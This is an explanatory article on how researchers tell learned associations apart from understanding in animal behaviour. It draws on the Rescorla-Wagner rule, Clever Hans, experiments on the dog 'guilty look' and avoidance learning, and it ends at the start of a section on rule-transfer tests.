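# How to tell a narrow learned association from general understanding in behaviour

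## What is the difference between a learned association and understanding?

Comparative psychology is the study of how different species, including humans, learn, remember and solve problems. Much of the research starts when an animal does something sensible and a researcher asks why. The animal may have learned from experience that one event goes with another, or it may grasp something more general, such as a cause, a rule or what another animal knows, and act on that. Philosophers of mind also discuss this question, because much of what we can justifiably believe about the minds of other species depends on telling these cases apart.

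Suppose a dog runs to the front door when its owner takes the lead from its hook. The dog may have seen the lead before so many walks that the sight of it is now enough to set it running, or it may realise that its owner is going out and means to take it along. Both explanations fit what the owner sees, and watching for ten years would not do much to help the owner choose between them, because the scene hardly changes from day to day. A similar question arises when a dog looks guilty before anyone has scolded it, and when wild crows drop nuts onto roads and come back for the cracked ones. The crows may have learned to use cars as nutcrackers, or dropping nuts from a height may be a habit that evolved before there were any cars (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Methods in Comparative Cognition*).

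### Conditioning

An association is a link between two events, or between a cue and a response, that an animal learns by experiencing them together. A cue is anything an animal can perceive that sets off or steers a response. In classical conditioning, one event comes to predict another, and the animal starts responding to the first. Ivan Pavlov's dogs salivated at the taste of food without any training. After a bell had sounded often enough before the food arrived, they salivated at the bell. In operant conditioning, the consequences of an action make it more or less frequent. A cat in a puzzle box tries different actions until one happens to open the box, and over many attempts it comes to perform that action quickly. Edward Thorndike called this tendency the law of effect. The dog at the door has probably learned in both ways. Its excitement at the lead is classical, and if barking there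 makes the owner hurry, the barking is operant.

An animal that has learned in either way also responds to new stimuli because they resemble the trained one, which is called stimulus generalisation. For example, a dog brought up on a leather lead will very likely run for a nylon one. A sensible response to something new therefore does not by itself show understanding.

An association can be more than a blind reflex. Thorndike held in 1898 that learning connects a stimulus to a response, and on that view the food need not be part of what the cat has learned. Since about 1970, as Pearce and Bouton (2001) describe in *Theories of Associative Learning in Animals*, theorists have paid more attention to links between one stimulus and another, and experiments suggest that a signal can call up a memory of the event that usually follows it. The dog that sees the lead may then, in a limited sense,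 have the walk in mind, but it need not understand why the two go together.

### How strong a link becomes

In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule for how much an animal learns on each occasion. The idea is that it learns in proportion to its surprise:

ΔV = α × β × (λ − ΣV)

V is the associative strength of a cue, roughly how firmly the cue predicts the outcome, and ΔV is the change in that strength on one trial. α and β are learning rates between 0 and 1. α depends on the cue and is higher for more noticeable cues, while β depends on the outcome. λ is the greatest associative strength the outcome can support, and it rises with the size of the outcome. ΣV is the total strength of all the cues present on the trial.

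If the lead has an α of 0.5, and the walk has a β of 0.8 and a λ of 100 (in arbitrary units), the product of the two rates, α and β, is 0.4. The lead therefore gains 40% of the remaining gap on each walk.

| Walk | ΣV before | Gap (λ − ΣV) | ΔV | Strength of the lead after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 40 | 60 | 24 | 64 |
| 3 | 64 | 36 | 14.4 | 78.4 |

Before the fourth walk, the owner also puts on a pair of boots, which the dog has never seen before and finds as noticeable as the lead. The strengths now sum to 78.4 + 0, so the gap is 21.6 and each cue gains 0.4 × 21.6, or 8.64. If the boots had appeared without the lead, they would have gained 40. If the two cues keep appearing together, they split the remaining gap equally, so the boots' strength can never exceed 10.8.

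Leon Kamin demonstrated this effect in rats. He gave them a foot shock after one stimulus, then added a second stimulus and gave the same shock after the pair. The rats learned very little about the second stimulus. Psychologists call this blocking. Pearce and Bouton regard the summed term as by far the most important feature of the rule, because in earlier theories each cue gained strength according to its own gap, regardless of the other cues present, and the boots would have gained their full 40. Cues also compete when neither has been trained before. If a light is more noticeable than a tone, and both precede the same outcome, the light gains most of the available strength. Siegel and Allan (1996) describe this result in *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model* under its older name, overshadowing.

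The rule reproduces the behaviour of Kamin's rats by subtraction, though somebody watching them might suppose they had reasoned that the second stimulus added no new information. It also covers learning that an expected outcome won't happen. If the owner picks up both the lead and a work bag and then leaves without the dog, λ is zero on that trial, the gap is −78.4, and the bag's strength falls to about −31. Next time, the bag will reduce the dog's excitement at the lead, much as if the dog had understood what the bag was for.

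The rule fails in some cases. For example, an animal that has met a cue many times with no consequence is later slow to learn about it, which a fixed α cannot explain. But most later theories have kept the principle of learning from error. "Mere association" therefore covers a family of quite capable processes, and anyone who dismisses a performance that way ought to specify which of them would produce it.

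### What understanding would add

"Understanding" has no agreed technical sense, and neither do related words such as "thought". Danón (2026), in *Animal Thought*, finds that some writers apply "thought" to nearly any cognitive process, while others reserve it for creatures that can evaluate and correct their own thoughts. Animal researchers have often defined complex cognition as whatever simple conditioning cannot easily explain. This makes conditioning and complex cognition competing explanations by definition. It also means that an animal could stop counting as understanding something because someone published a better theory of conditioning, even though the animal had not changed.

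Understanding here means grasping a relation, such as a cause, a rule or what another individual knows, and using it to guide behaviour in situations that share the relation but look different. To meet this definition, a dog would have to respond to its owner being about to go out, whatever the signs were that day. The animal does not need language or conscious awareness of its reasons for responding.

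In *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1990) starts from the problem that behaviour shows what an animal thinks only if we know what it wants, and shows what it wants only if we know what it thinks. An animal that climbs a tree may want warmth and think there is a fire up there, or want food and think the treetop is edible. Because any such pair can be made to fit a single episode, Bennett concludes that "one-shot deals are uninterpretable".

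The remedy is to look at many episodes under two constraints. The animal's wants must stay fairly stable, or change for visible reasons, as when it has just eaten, and its beliefs must depend in some regular way on what its senses take in. Bennett adds that we should explain behaviour by the belief that P only if it occurs in a class of sensory situations that we can mark off using the concept of P, and not by any lower-level description. For example, a sea creature might wave its tentacles and draw them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. The movement gets it food, but "chemical present" already covers every occasion, so the explanation doesn't need the idea of getting food. Another animal's feeding occasions might have no smell, shape or sound in common, only the fact that each time there is something it can do to get food. We can't describe that class without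 mentioning getting food, so we can mention it in describing what the animal thinks. Since animals make mistakes, Bennett lets the class include situations that merely resemble, to that animal's senses, ones where it can get food.

Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, applies the test to an alarm call. An animal calls whenever a black patch appears near the middle of a clear sky and fills at least one per cent of its visual field. An observer who suspects a simple trigger should vary everything else and see whether the patch still produces the call. Suppose it does, but dozens of other kinds of stimulus turn out to produce the call too. If the observer finds a faint smell or a high-pitched sound present every time, a simple trigger can still explain the call. The occasions may also have nothing in common. But if the one thing they share is that each gives the animal evidence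 of a predator nearby, the observer has good reason to attribute that belief to the animal. The call can be identical every time, because what matters is the variety of situations that produce it. Bennett thinks the reverse case, in which one unvarying cue is followed by whatever movement happens to suit, is impossible. He says it would be "just magic", because the animal would have no way to tell when to jump left and when to jump right.

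The rule improves on intuition, but the dog example shows a weakness in it. Over the years, the dog may come to run to the door at the sight of the lead or the boots, the jingle of keys, or the click of a laptop closing at six. These cues don't look or sound alike, but each is evidence of a walk, so by Bennett's rule the dog believes a walk is coming. Yet conditioning would produce the same set of cues, because a cue gains strength by preceding walks. Deciding whether this shared history is a "lower" way of grouping the cues seems to require a general account of what makes one explanation lower than another, which Bennett admits to not having.

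### Reasons that do not travel

Bennett's examples are the two ends of a range, from a creature with one chemical trigger to a creature whose beliefs can combine with anything else it knows. In *Making sense of animals*, the philosopher Susan Hurley argues that many animals fall between these extremes, on what she calls islands of practical rationality. Such an animal acts for reasons of its own in some contexts, but those reasons are not available to it in others.

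Two conditions must hold for a reason to be the animal's own. First, the animal must be able to try several means to one end and use one means for several ends. Salivating at a bell does not meet this condition, because the dog does not salivate in order to get food. Second, the animal must be able to make mistakes. A thermostat shows why this condition is needed. It does different things in different conditions to reach one temperature, but it could not be mistaken in pursuing one target rather than another. Hurley thinks animals can make genuine mistakes because they have more complex control, along with functions supplied by evolution, but concedes that there is no conclusive argument for this.

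The best illustration is a chimpanzee called Sheba, whom Sarah Boysen had taught the numerals 1 to 4. Sheba saw two dishes of candies, one fuller than the other. The dish she pointed to went to another chimpanzee, and she received the remaining one. She kept pointing to the fuller dish, well above chance, and so kept getting fewer candies. Boysen then replaced the candies with numerals. Without further training, Sheba chose the smaller numeral, again well above chance, and received the larger reward. When the candies returned, she went back to pointing to the fuller dish.

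On Hurley's reading, the numerals gave Sheba access to a reason that the sight of candies did not. One could reply that she had the reason all along but could not resist pointing at food. A later experiment paired a dish of candies with a numeral. If temptation were the only problem, candies should have been harder to resist beside a numeral than beside other candies. Three chimpanzees did as well on these mixed pairs as on numerals alone, which favours Hurley. Of the other two, one tended to choose candies whatever their number, and the other tended to choose numerals. This settles little with so few animals, and Hurley's case does not depend on it, but the experiment shows what a context-bound reason would look like.

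Other philosophers credit animals with rather less. In Danón's account, Michael Dummett granted them only "proto-thoughts", which are perceptual and practical and can't be separated from what the animal is doing at the time. Such a thought is correct if the action it prescribes succeeds and incorrect if it fails, but it is not aptly called true or false. Ruth Millikan holds that many animals, perhaps all, have only "pushmi-pullyu" representations, which describe a situation and direct action at once, whereas a person has to combine a belief that describes with a desire that directs to reach a decision. For the dog, the lead would mean something like *walk-coming-so-to-the-door*, with no inference in between.

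Dummett's and Millikan's views differ on how far an animal's thoughts can extend beyond its present surroundings. For Millikan, a pushmi-pullyu representation can be about something distant in space or time, as long as something the animal currently perceives triggers it. The western scrub jay, for example, hides food in many places and, when it returns, avoids searching for perishable items that have been hidden too long to be fresh. Its behaviour depends on a past event and the time elapsed since, which is hard for Dummett's view to explain. Millikan can explain it if seeing the hiding place triggers the representation. Millikan's view differs from Hurley's in another way. The animals Hurley describes fit means to ends, whereas an animal with only pushmi-pullyu representations has no separate ends to fit means to.

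### How widely, and by what process

Talk of "general understanding" conflates the range of situations in which a behaviour appears with the process that produces it. The range alone does not establish the process, although it is easy to assume that narrow behaviour comes from association and broad behaviour from understanding.

A broad ability that looks logical can rest on association. One example is transitive inference, the step from "A is greater than B" and "B is greater than C" to "A is greater than C". Some psychologists of human reasoning have explained it by the way people decode sentences and arrange the items in a mental row, but researchers then found it in chimpanzees, squirrel monkeys, rats and pigeons. Siegel and Allan report that Clive Wynne compared several associative explanations and found that a model built on the Rescorla–Wagner rule could account for the results under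 all the conditions then in the literature. In such models, training on neighbouring pairs leaves the items with graded strengths, and the animal picks the stronger of any two without representing an order.

Hurley uses the same inference to make the opposite point, that poor transfer is compatible with understanding just as good transfer is compatible with association. A monkey might see A dominate B and B dominate C, and treat A as dominant over C in pursuing all sorts of goals, yet be unable to rank three fruit trees from two comparisons of their fruit. Hurley offers this only as a possibility, but something similar holds for people. Peter Wason showed subjects four cards reading D, F, 3 and 7, and asked which they must turn over to test the rule that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. The answer is D and 7. Between 90 and 95 per cent chose D alone or D and 3, including people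 trained in logic. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby found that people do get the answer right when the rule is that anyone who takes a benefit must meet a requirement, so that testing it means looking for cheats. Nobody concludes from the failures on Wason's cards that humans understand nothing about conditionals.

Association and understanding can also coexist in one person. People who judge which foods gave a patient an allergic reaction show blocking, as Kamin's rats did, although they presumably know what an allergy is. The philosopher Mike Dacey treats "association" as an abstract filler term that many different mechanisms could fit. David Papineau and Cecilia Heyes have urged researchers to explain how animals do specific things instead of asking whether they are rational in general.

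Writers on the subject still disagree about whether the process matters at all. Bennett imagines an animal whose behaviour fully justifies saying that it believes P, and then supposes that its brain turns out to contain thousands of separate mechanisms, one for each pairing of input and output, with no single item responsible for the pattern. Would we still say that the animal believes P? Bennett is sometimes strongly inclined to answer "Why not?", but at other times writes as though a belief must be something inside the animal that simplifies its task. Hurley holds more firmly that rationality is a matter of what the animal can do, even if the brain processes behind it proved too tangled to make sense of. On that view, establishing the full range of the behaviour, including what the animal would do in situations it has not yet met, settles whether it understands. Most experimenters take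 understanding to be a kind of process, so they can treat even a very wide range of behaviour only as evidence of it.

### One behaviour, several processes

Several cognitive processes can each produce any given behaviour, so experimenters cannot tell from the behaviour which one produced it. Taylor, Bastos and colleagues call this a many-to-one mapping problem in *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*.

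B. F. Skinner and Robert Epstein turned this into a research programme. Wolfgang Köhler had hung a banana two to three metres above the ground in an enclosure with a small wooden box, and how his chimpanzees dealt with the problem became a standard example of insight. *Columban Simulation Project 2.0* describes how Skinner and Epstein tried to reproduce this and other performances credited to chimpanzees in pigeons. They trained the birds in a series of phases, then placed them in a new situation. A successful simulation shows that a history of reinforcement can be enough to produce the behaviour, but not that the chimpanzees acquired it in the same way. Gordon Gallup, who had found that chimpanzees recognise themselves in mirrors, made this objection when pigeons appeared to match that result. He argued that we learn little about how one species came by a behaviour by training another, step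 by step, to mimic it.

The objection that similar graphs need not mean similar processes is sound, but it doesn't show that the processes differ. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* accepts the objection and points out that there is virtually no evidence that pigeons solve complex tasks differently from monkeys once differences in test conditions are taken into account. A researcher who would credit the monkey but not the pigeon with understanding on the same results needs some further reason.

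When two explanations predict different behaviour, Bennett advises looking for behaviour that fits only one of them. When they predict exactly the same behaviour, researchers have often fallen back on Morgan's canon, the 1894 rule against invoking a higher mental faculty when a lower one would do. More evidence could decide the case of the dog at the door. To test the dog, its owner would need a sign of a coming walk that has never preceded one before and resembles nothing that has. If the dog ran to the door at that sign, its learned cues would not explain why. If it stayed in its basket, the owner would learn less, since a dog that understands walks may still have missed the sign.

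## What is an animal responding to when it reacts before punishment?

A dog that cowers while its owner is still taking off a coat may be reacting to its memory of chewing the cushion, to the sight of stuffing on the floor, or to an owner who walked in a little stiffly, half expecting trouble. At home these cues nearly always occur together, so to separate them, an experimenter has to remove one, leave the others in place, and see whether the dog still cowers. The classic demonstration of this method is the study of a horse called Clever Hans.

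### Clever Hans

Hans's owner, Wilhelm von Osten, a retired mathematics teacher in Berlin, had spent four years teaching the horse with wooden pins, a counting frame and carrots. By 1904 he was showing Hans daily in a courtyard, free of charge. Hans answered questions by tapping his right forefoot, moving his head, or walking over to the thing the questioner named. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst (1911) lists the abilities people attributed to the horse. Asked for two-fifths plus a half, he tapped nine and then ten. He gave the factors of 28, spelled words using a numbered table of letters, told the time, and identified the note that spoiled a chord. Experienced teachers put him at about the level of a child of 13 or 14.

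Many people suspected a trick, but von Osten took no money, and Hans also answered other questioners while von Osten was away. In September 1904 a group of thirteen, including a circus manager, a zoo director and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, watched for signals over two long sessions. They saw none and ruled out both deliberate signals and unintentional ones of any familiar kind. The group had looked only into whether anyone was cheating, and it recommended a proper investigation, but much of the public took its findings to mean that Hans could think. Stumpf began the investigation in October, with Pfungst running the experiments.

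Pfungst started with questions that nobody present could answer. If Hans worked out the answers himself, the questioner's ignorance should have made no difference. To test the horse's reading, Pfungst showed him number cards that no person could see. To test his arithmetic, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could add them. Pfungst mixed these trials with ordinary ones, in which the questioner knew the answer, to rule out tiredness or mood as the cause of the failures.

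| Task | Questioner knew the answer | Questioner did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 98% right (42 trials) | 8% right (49 trials) |
| Finding a written word | 100% right (14 trials) | 0% right (12 trials) |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 right | 3 of 31 right |

In one series of tests, von Osten asked Hans to tap the number on a card that von Osten could not see. The card read 8, but Hans tapped 14. Once von Osten knew the number, Hans tapped 8.

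In a second test, the questioner knew the answer, but Hans wore large blinders and could not always see him. Hans was right in 89% of the 56 trials in which the questioner was in view, and in 6% of the 35 in which he was certainly out of sight. Pfungst separately counted another 11 trials in which he could not be sure what the horse had seen. Hans's admirers had held that he failed with ignorant questioners because he could tell they were ignorant, lost respect for them, and played the fool. That explanation doesn't apply to this test, because the questioner knew the answer.

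Keeping the doubtful trials separate mattered a good deal. With the smaller blinders von Osten had supplied earlier, it was doubtful in 39 of 108 trials whether Hans could see. He got 72% of these right, against 24% of the trials in which he definitely could not see. Von Osten lumped the two groups together. By that count, Hans answered correctly a little over half the time with his eyes covered, which would have looked like proof that he did not need to see anyone.

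Hans needed to see the questioner's head. After asking a question, people leaned forward very slightly, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the right number, the questioner's head jerked up slightly, and Hans stopped. Von Osten didn't know he was making these movements, which were so small that the circus manager had missed them. Questioners leaned further forward when they expected a large number, and the further they leaned, the faster Hans tapped, which made him seem impatient with long sums.

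Pfungst then tested the explanation by controlling his own head movements. He could make Hans tap any number by moving his head on purpose, without asking a question, and could make Hans fail by suppressing the movement. He also had observers time the questioner's head and the horse's hoof with separate stopwatches. With Pfungst and one other questioner, the head nearly always moved first. The timings for von Osten were much less clear, as Pfungst admitted.

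His account of how Hans learned this is ordinary conditioning. The pins, balls and number words changed from one lesson to the next, and only the teacher's straightening up regularly came just before a carrot. Because von Osten's head movement predicted the carrot almost perfectly, the Rescorla–Wagner rule implies that the pins and number words could gain little associative strength. Hans never needed to count, so the lessons were a poor test of whether he could have learned to. They therefore don't establish Stumpf's larger conclusion that animals up to and including horses are incapable of conceptual thought, which he based on the lack of any trace of it after four years of such patient teaching.

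### Three possible triggers of the guilty look

Dog owners give similar descriptions of the guilty look. The dog lowers its head, flattens its ears, avoids the owner's eye, wags its tail low and fast, lifts a paw, or slinks off under the bed. According to Scientific American's *Do Dogs Feel Guilty?*, 74% of owners believe dogs experience guilt. Many say their dog does this before they have found any damage. Since nobody has scolded the dog yet, it seems to know what it did.

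The look could be a response to what the dog did, to the visible evidence of it, or to the owner's manner. Guilt would have to depend on what the dog did. A dog that responds to the evidence or to the owner may only have learned what tends to happen next. The owners' point about timing does not rule out their manner, because animals can respond to cues that people don't know they are giving, as Hans did with his questioners' movements. An owner worried about the state of the kitchen may well come through the door differently.

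Vollmer (1977), in *Do mischievous dogs reveal their "guilt"?*, described an attempt to test whether a dog was reacting to its own misdeed or to the evidence of one. A client's dog, Nicki, had begun shredding paper when left alone, and the owner thought it did so out of spite. Vollmer had the owner shred the paper, leave the house and come back. According to Scientific American's *The Guilty Looking Companion*, Nicki still looked guilty.

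Nicki had done nothing that day, so the look cannot have come from knowledge of a fresh misdeed. The obvious alternative is that the dog was reacting to the paper on the floor. But Vollmer's trial involved one dog in one household, and the owner had torn up the paper and was presumably watching for the look on the way in. The trial did not control for the owner's manner, which is a serious gap because the case of Hans showed that an animal can respond to cues people give unintentionally.

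### The deed or the scolding

Alexandra Horowitz, a psychologist at Barnard College, closed this gap in *Disambiguating the "guilty look"* (2009), a study of 14 dogs. An owner told the dog not to eat a treat and left the room. Then either the dog got the treat or the experimenter took it away, so it was gone in both cases when the owner returned. Owners knew only what Horowitz told them, which was false in half of the conditions. They scolded the dog if they believed it had eaten the treat and greeted it warmly if they believed it had obeyed. As a result, dogs were sometimes scolded after obeying or greeted warmly after disobeying, both of which are rare at home.

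Horowitz counted the behaviours that owners associate with guilt. The dogs showed more of these behaviours when their owners scolded rather than greeted them, whether or not the dogs had eaten the treat. Scientific American reports that dogs that had eaten it looked no guiltier than dogs that had not. The American Kennel Club's *Do Dogs Feel Guilt* quotes Horowitz describing the look as "a response to owner cues".

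The most intense looks came from dogs that had obeyed but were scolded anyway. One possible reason is that dogs that had eaten the treat expected a scolding, while the obedient dogs were surprised and so more frightened. If so, what a dog had done affected what it expected, though the effect showed only once the scolding had begun. Such an expectation is far from guilt, but it would mean that the dogs were not responding only to their owners.

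Patricia McConnell, an applied animal behaviourist, raised a different problem. The dogs that ate the treat had received it from a person, so they may not have thought they were disobeying, in which case they would have had no reason to show guilt. McConnell thought Horowitz's follow-up tests dealt with this problem and supported the original result.

The experiment also did not test the owners' main claim, which is that the look comes before any scolding. Horowitz observed how dogs behaved while their owners were scolding or greeting them.

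### The look before any scolding

Julie Hecht and colleagues in Budapest tested that claim in a 2012 study. They first recorded how each of 64 dogs greeted its owner after a short separation. Then they established a rule that food on a table was for people, and left the dog alone with the food. The owner returned, unable to see whether any was missing, and had to judge from the dog's greeting whether it had eaten. Dogs that had broken the rule were no more likely to look guilty during this greeting than dogs that had kept it.

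Yet nearly 75% of the owners judged correctly, seemingly because some of them had other information. In an earlier round, before the rule was in place, they had seen whether their dog took the food, and a dog that steals once will probably steal again. When the researchers excluded these owners, the rest did no better than chance. Hecht concludes that owners could not tell what had happened from the dog's behaviour alone.

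One finding is weak evidence for the opposite view. At a later greeting, when the dogs had no chance to break the rule, only those that had eaten earlier were more likely to keep looking guilty. That could be a lasting effect of eating the food or of a scolding that followed. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the dogs chose whether to eat, and dogs that steal food in front of strangers may differ from those that don't in many ways, including how often their owners have shouted at them.

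Ostojić, Tkalčić and Clayton (2015), in *Are owners' reports of their dogs' 'guilty look' influenced ...*, tested 96 dogs in Croatia, in their own homes or other familiar places. The owner put down a piece of food, usually ham, forbade the dog to take it, and went out. The experimenter then decided whether the dog ate the food, either letting the dog have it or removing it. For half the dogs in each case, the experimenter put food back on the same spot so that none appeared to be missing. The owner returned, watched the dog for ten seconds without speaking to or touching it, and said whether it had eaten the food.

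The number of owners in each group who thought that their dog had eaten the food was as follows.

| | Food back in place | Food missing |
|---|---|---|
| Dog had eaten it | 15 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Experimenter had removed it | 11 of 24 | 15 of 24 |

The top row should have the higher numbers if the deed produced the look, and the right-hand column should if the evidence did. But every row and every column adds up to 26 out of 48, and no single group differed reliably from guessing.

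The study found no effect of either the deed or the evidence, although Nicki's case had suggested that the evidence was the explanation. Owners had reported that the look appeared before any scolding, but no experiment had yet confirmed this.

The study found little difference, but with 48 dogs on each side of a comparison, its figures are compatible with a true difference of up to about 20 percentage points. The measure was also indirect, since the researchers recorded the owners' guesses and not the dogs' postures. Owners may notice things about their own dog that a stranger would miss, but Hecht's study had already shown how unreliable such guesses can be. Finally, a missing slice of ham is a rather faint cue, because the dog has to notice that something is absent, whereas Nicki was surrounded by torn paper.

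Ostojić and colleagues worried most about the experimenter, who stayed with the dog throughout. Another person moving about and handling the food might have interfered with the dog's memory of the ban. When a dog was slow to eat, the experimenter tapped the floor beside the food, and the dog may have taken this as permission. They suggested replacing the experimenter with an automatic device. Ostojić has also proposed testing dogs in the exact situation where their owners report the look, with a cue chosen for each dog.

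That second suggestion follows from how animals generally learn about danger. A dog has no reason to fear the absence of ham unless missing ham has led to trouble before.

### How a response can come before the harm

Suppose a light goes out ten seconds before an animal gets a shock, and the animal can prevent the shock by jumping over a barrier first. Initially, it jumps only after the shock starts. After some repetitions, it jumps when the light goes out and avoids the shock. Psychologists call this avoidance learning, and the light going out is the warning signal.

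It is not obvious what keeps the animal jumping, because operant conditioning needs a consequence and nothing happens after a successful jump. The animal may expect a shock and jump to prevent it. In the 1940s the psychologist O. Hobart Mowrer proposed an explanation that doesn't require such foresight, which became known as two-factor theory. The first factor is classical conditioning, in which the signal comes to produce fear because it has preceded shocks. The second is operant conditioning, in which jumping takes the animal away from the signal and the drop in fear rewards the jump. In this theory, the animal jumps to escape the fear it already feels rather than to prevent a shock.

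In 1953, Richard Solomon, Leon Kamin and Lyman Wynne published the best-known experiments on how long such a response lasts. They trained dogs to jump between the two halves of a box when a signal warned of a severe shock, which most learned to do within a few trials. When the researchers then switched the shock off, the dogs kept jumping. Two hundred trials later they typically showed no sign of stopping, and many were jumping sooner after the signal than before. The researchers tried blocking the way with a sheet of glass, so that a dog had to sit through the signal and find that it was safe, and they tried shocking dogs for jumping. Neither measure did much by itself, but the two combined stopped most of the dogs that had persisted.

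Such persistence is hard to explain with two-factor theory. Each signal without a shock should weaken the dog's fear, leaving less relief to reward the next jump. The dogs did look calmer over time, but they kept jumping. Solomon and Wynne suggested in 1954 that a practised dog jumps before much fear can develop, so it never stays with the signal long enough to unlearn the fear. Another possible explanation, based on the Rescorla–Wagner rule, is that the jump itself becomes a signal of safety. The dog would then expect no shock after jumping, so the absence of one would not weaken its fear of the signal.

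The experiments are also consistent with something closer to understanding. In 1973 Martin Seligman and James Johnston proposed that the animal has two expectations, that jumping leads to no shock and that staying put leads to one. Every safe landing confirms the first. Once the shocks stop, the second is false, but an animal that always jumps never finds that out. Someone who carries a lucky charm on every flight likewise never learns what would happen without it, yet people clearly have expectations about flying. The dogs' continued jumping therefore shows that the response can outlast the danger, but not whether they were acting on a fear or on a belief.

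### What this predicts about the guilty look

The look makes sense as avoidance, with the owner's anger in place of the shock. The warning signal could be anything that has regularly come just before that anger, such as a mess on the floor together with the sound of the front door. The primatologist Frans de Waal sums up what such a dog has learned as "Evidence + Owner = Trouble". The look may also be rewarded, since nearly 60% of the owners in Hecht's survey said it led them to scold their dog less. If so, the dog's posture is partly a classically conditioned fear response and partly an operant response, which owners maintain by scolding less when they see it.

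The timing also explains why a dog that owners say "knows it was wrong" does the same thing the next day. Nicki shredded the paper while the house was empty. The scolding came perhaps hours later, but within seconds of the owner walking in and finding the paper. Conditioning mostly links events that are close together in time, so a dog in that position learns to fear the combination of owner and paper and learns almost nothing about shredding.

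This account predicts that a dog will show the look before any scolding, but only in response to cues that the dog has learned to associate with scolding. The owners in Croatia had just put down a piece of ham at an experimenter's request, and many of the dogs may never have been scolded after ham disappeared from the floor. The negative result is therefore roughly what conditioning predicts, and it is weak evidence about how a dog that has often raided the bin reacts when it hears the key in the lock.

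Experiments reported in 2018 deliberately gave dogs such a history. Each dog waited in a room with one of two neutral objects and heard keys and a rattling doorknob for ten seconds before its owner came in. The owner acted happy if one object was in the room and unhappy if it was the other. During those ten seconds, the dogs came to show the guilty postures more often and for longer when the room held the object paired with an unhappy owner. They also spent more time away from the door or hiding.

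So owners are probably right that the guilty look can come before they have said or done anything. But the same experiments undercut their conclusion that the dog feels guilty, because the dogs had not misbehaved and an object in the room was enough to make them look as though they had. To support guilt, an experiment would have to show that the look depends on whether the dog misbehaved when the evidence, the owner and the dog's history with both are the same, and so far none has.

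### Does a ban outlast the person who gave it?

A dog can feel guilty about breaking a rule only if it still thinks the rule applies. In the experiments with forbidden food, the owner gave an order, left, and came back a little later. By then, the dog may no longer have thought the order applied.

Hertel, Kaminski and Tomasello (2014), in *Generalize or Personalize*, tested this with 39 pet dogs in Leipzig. An experimenter put a treat in each of two dishes, one much closer to the dog. When the dogs could choose freely, they took the nearer treat in an average of 3.1 trials out of 4. Then the experimenter stood behind the nearer dish, guarded it with her hands and told the dog firmly, "This is mine!" She repeated this before every test. In some tests she stayed. In others she left the room for five seconds and came back, or left and a second woman took her place. The dogs could then go to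 either dish, and nobody corrected them if they took the forbidden treat.

| Situation | Average number of trials, out of 4, in which dogs took the nearer treat |
|---|---|
| No ban | 3.1 |
| Ban, and the same woman stays | 1.3 |
| Ban, and the same woman leaves and returns | 1.9 |
| Ban, and a different woman comes in | 2.3 |

An earlier study by József Topál and colleagues had suggested that dogs tie what they learn from a person to that person. The new results only partly fit this, because the dogs disobeyed more with a stranger than with the woman who had given the order, but also disobeyed more when she had stepped outside for five seconds and returned. Hertel and colleagues conclude that the dogs associated the ban with the immediate situation, and that interrupting the situation weakened that association. Dogs that had the leave-and-return tests late in the session disobeyed less in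 them than dogs that had them first, so the dogs seem to have learned with repetition that the ban still held when she came back.

Even with a stranger, the dogs took the nearer treat less often than when there was no ban, so some of what they had learned carried over. The ban itself was also ambiguous. If someone said "This is mine" about a piece of food and left, and another person came in and said nothing, a human guest might also conclude that the food was now available. A dog that went for the dish may therefore have failed to grasp a general rule, or it may have grasped a narrower one quite well. The dogs also may not have read the returning woman's posture as a warning. Hertel and colleagues point out that a person standing silently over a dish may simply draw a dog's attention to it.

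Still, the result matters for the guilty look. If five seconds' absence weakens a ban this much, some of the dogs in Croatia may have eaten the ham with no sense that it was still forbidden. Their owners could not have seen guilt in them, whether or not dogs are capable of it. Hecht's team similarly worried that unfamiliar people and surroundings may have left the dogs in their own experiment with little attention for a new rule. Both teams recommended studying more natural situations, and Hecht's recommended using a rule already established between dog and owner. Such a rule would make a much fairer test of guilt, but it would also bring back the cues learned over years of scolding, which the experiments were designed to exclude.

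### Fear and guilt

Horowitz tested whether a certain set of postures reveals that a dog has disobeyed, and found that it doesn't. She did not test whether dogs feel guilt. People can feel guilty without showing it, and an innocent person can look guilty when accused, so a guilty look is unreliable evidence of guilt even in humans. If the look doesn't indicate guilt in dogs, its absence after a dog disobeys doesn't show that the dog feels none. Researchers testing for guilt would need to find a different behaviour that does depend on whether the dog disobeyed, perhaps an attempt to make amends.

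A conditioned response can involve fear. Two-factor theory explains avoidance by supposing that the animal is afraid, and conditioning is one of the main ways in which animals, including people, come to fear things. The lowered head and tucked tail are among the displays dogs and wolves use to defuse a threat, so Nicki's behaviour on seeing the owner and the paper is fairly good evidence of fear but poor evidence of remorse. Solomon's dogs kept jumping after they had stopped looking frightened, so a habit that began in fear can evidently continue with less of it, but a dog that freezes or hides under the bed is not calm in the way those dogs were.

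An owner who takes the look for a confession may feel justified in scolding the dog, which gives it one more reason to dread the owner's return. Hecht warns that this can turn into a cycle of destruction and appeasement, in which the look grows more exaggerated while the boredom or anxiety that led the dog to wreck the room goes untreated.

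## Does applying a rule to new examples show that the rule was understood?

The Leipzig experimenters changed the woman behind the dish and kept the food where it was, to see how much of the ban the dogs would carry over to the new woman. A transfer test of a rule works similarly. The experimenter trains an animal on some examples of the rule, then presents new ones. If the animal treats the new examples as the rule requires, it has learned more than a list of the old ones. But it still may not have learned the rule, because new examples usually share other features with the old ones.

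### Building the test

Suppose a pigeon has to peck when two coloured lights match and hold back when they differ. It is trained on red–red, green–green, red–green and green–red. The bird could memorise what to do for each pair, so a perfect score in training is no evidence that it has noticed sameness. The test therefore needs new colours, such as blue and yellow.

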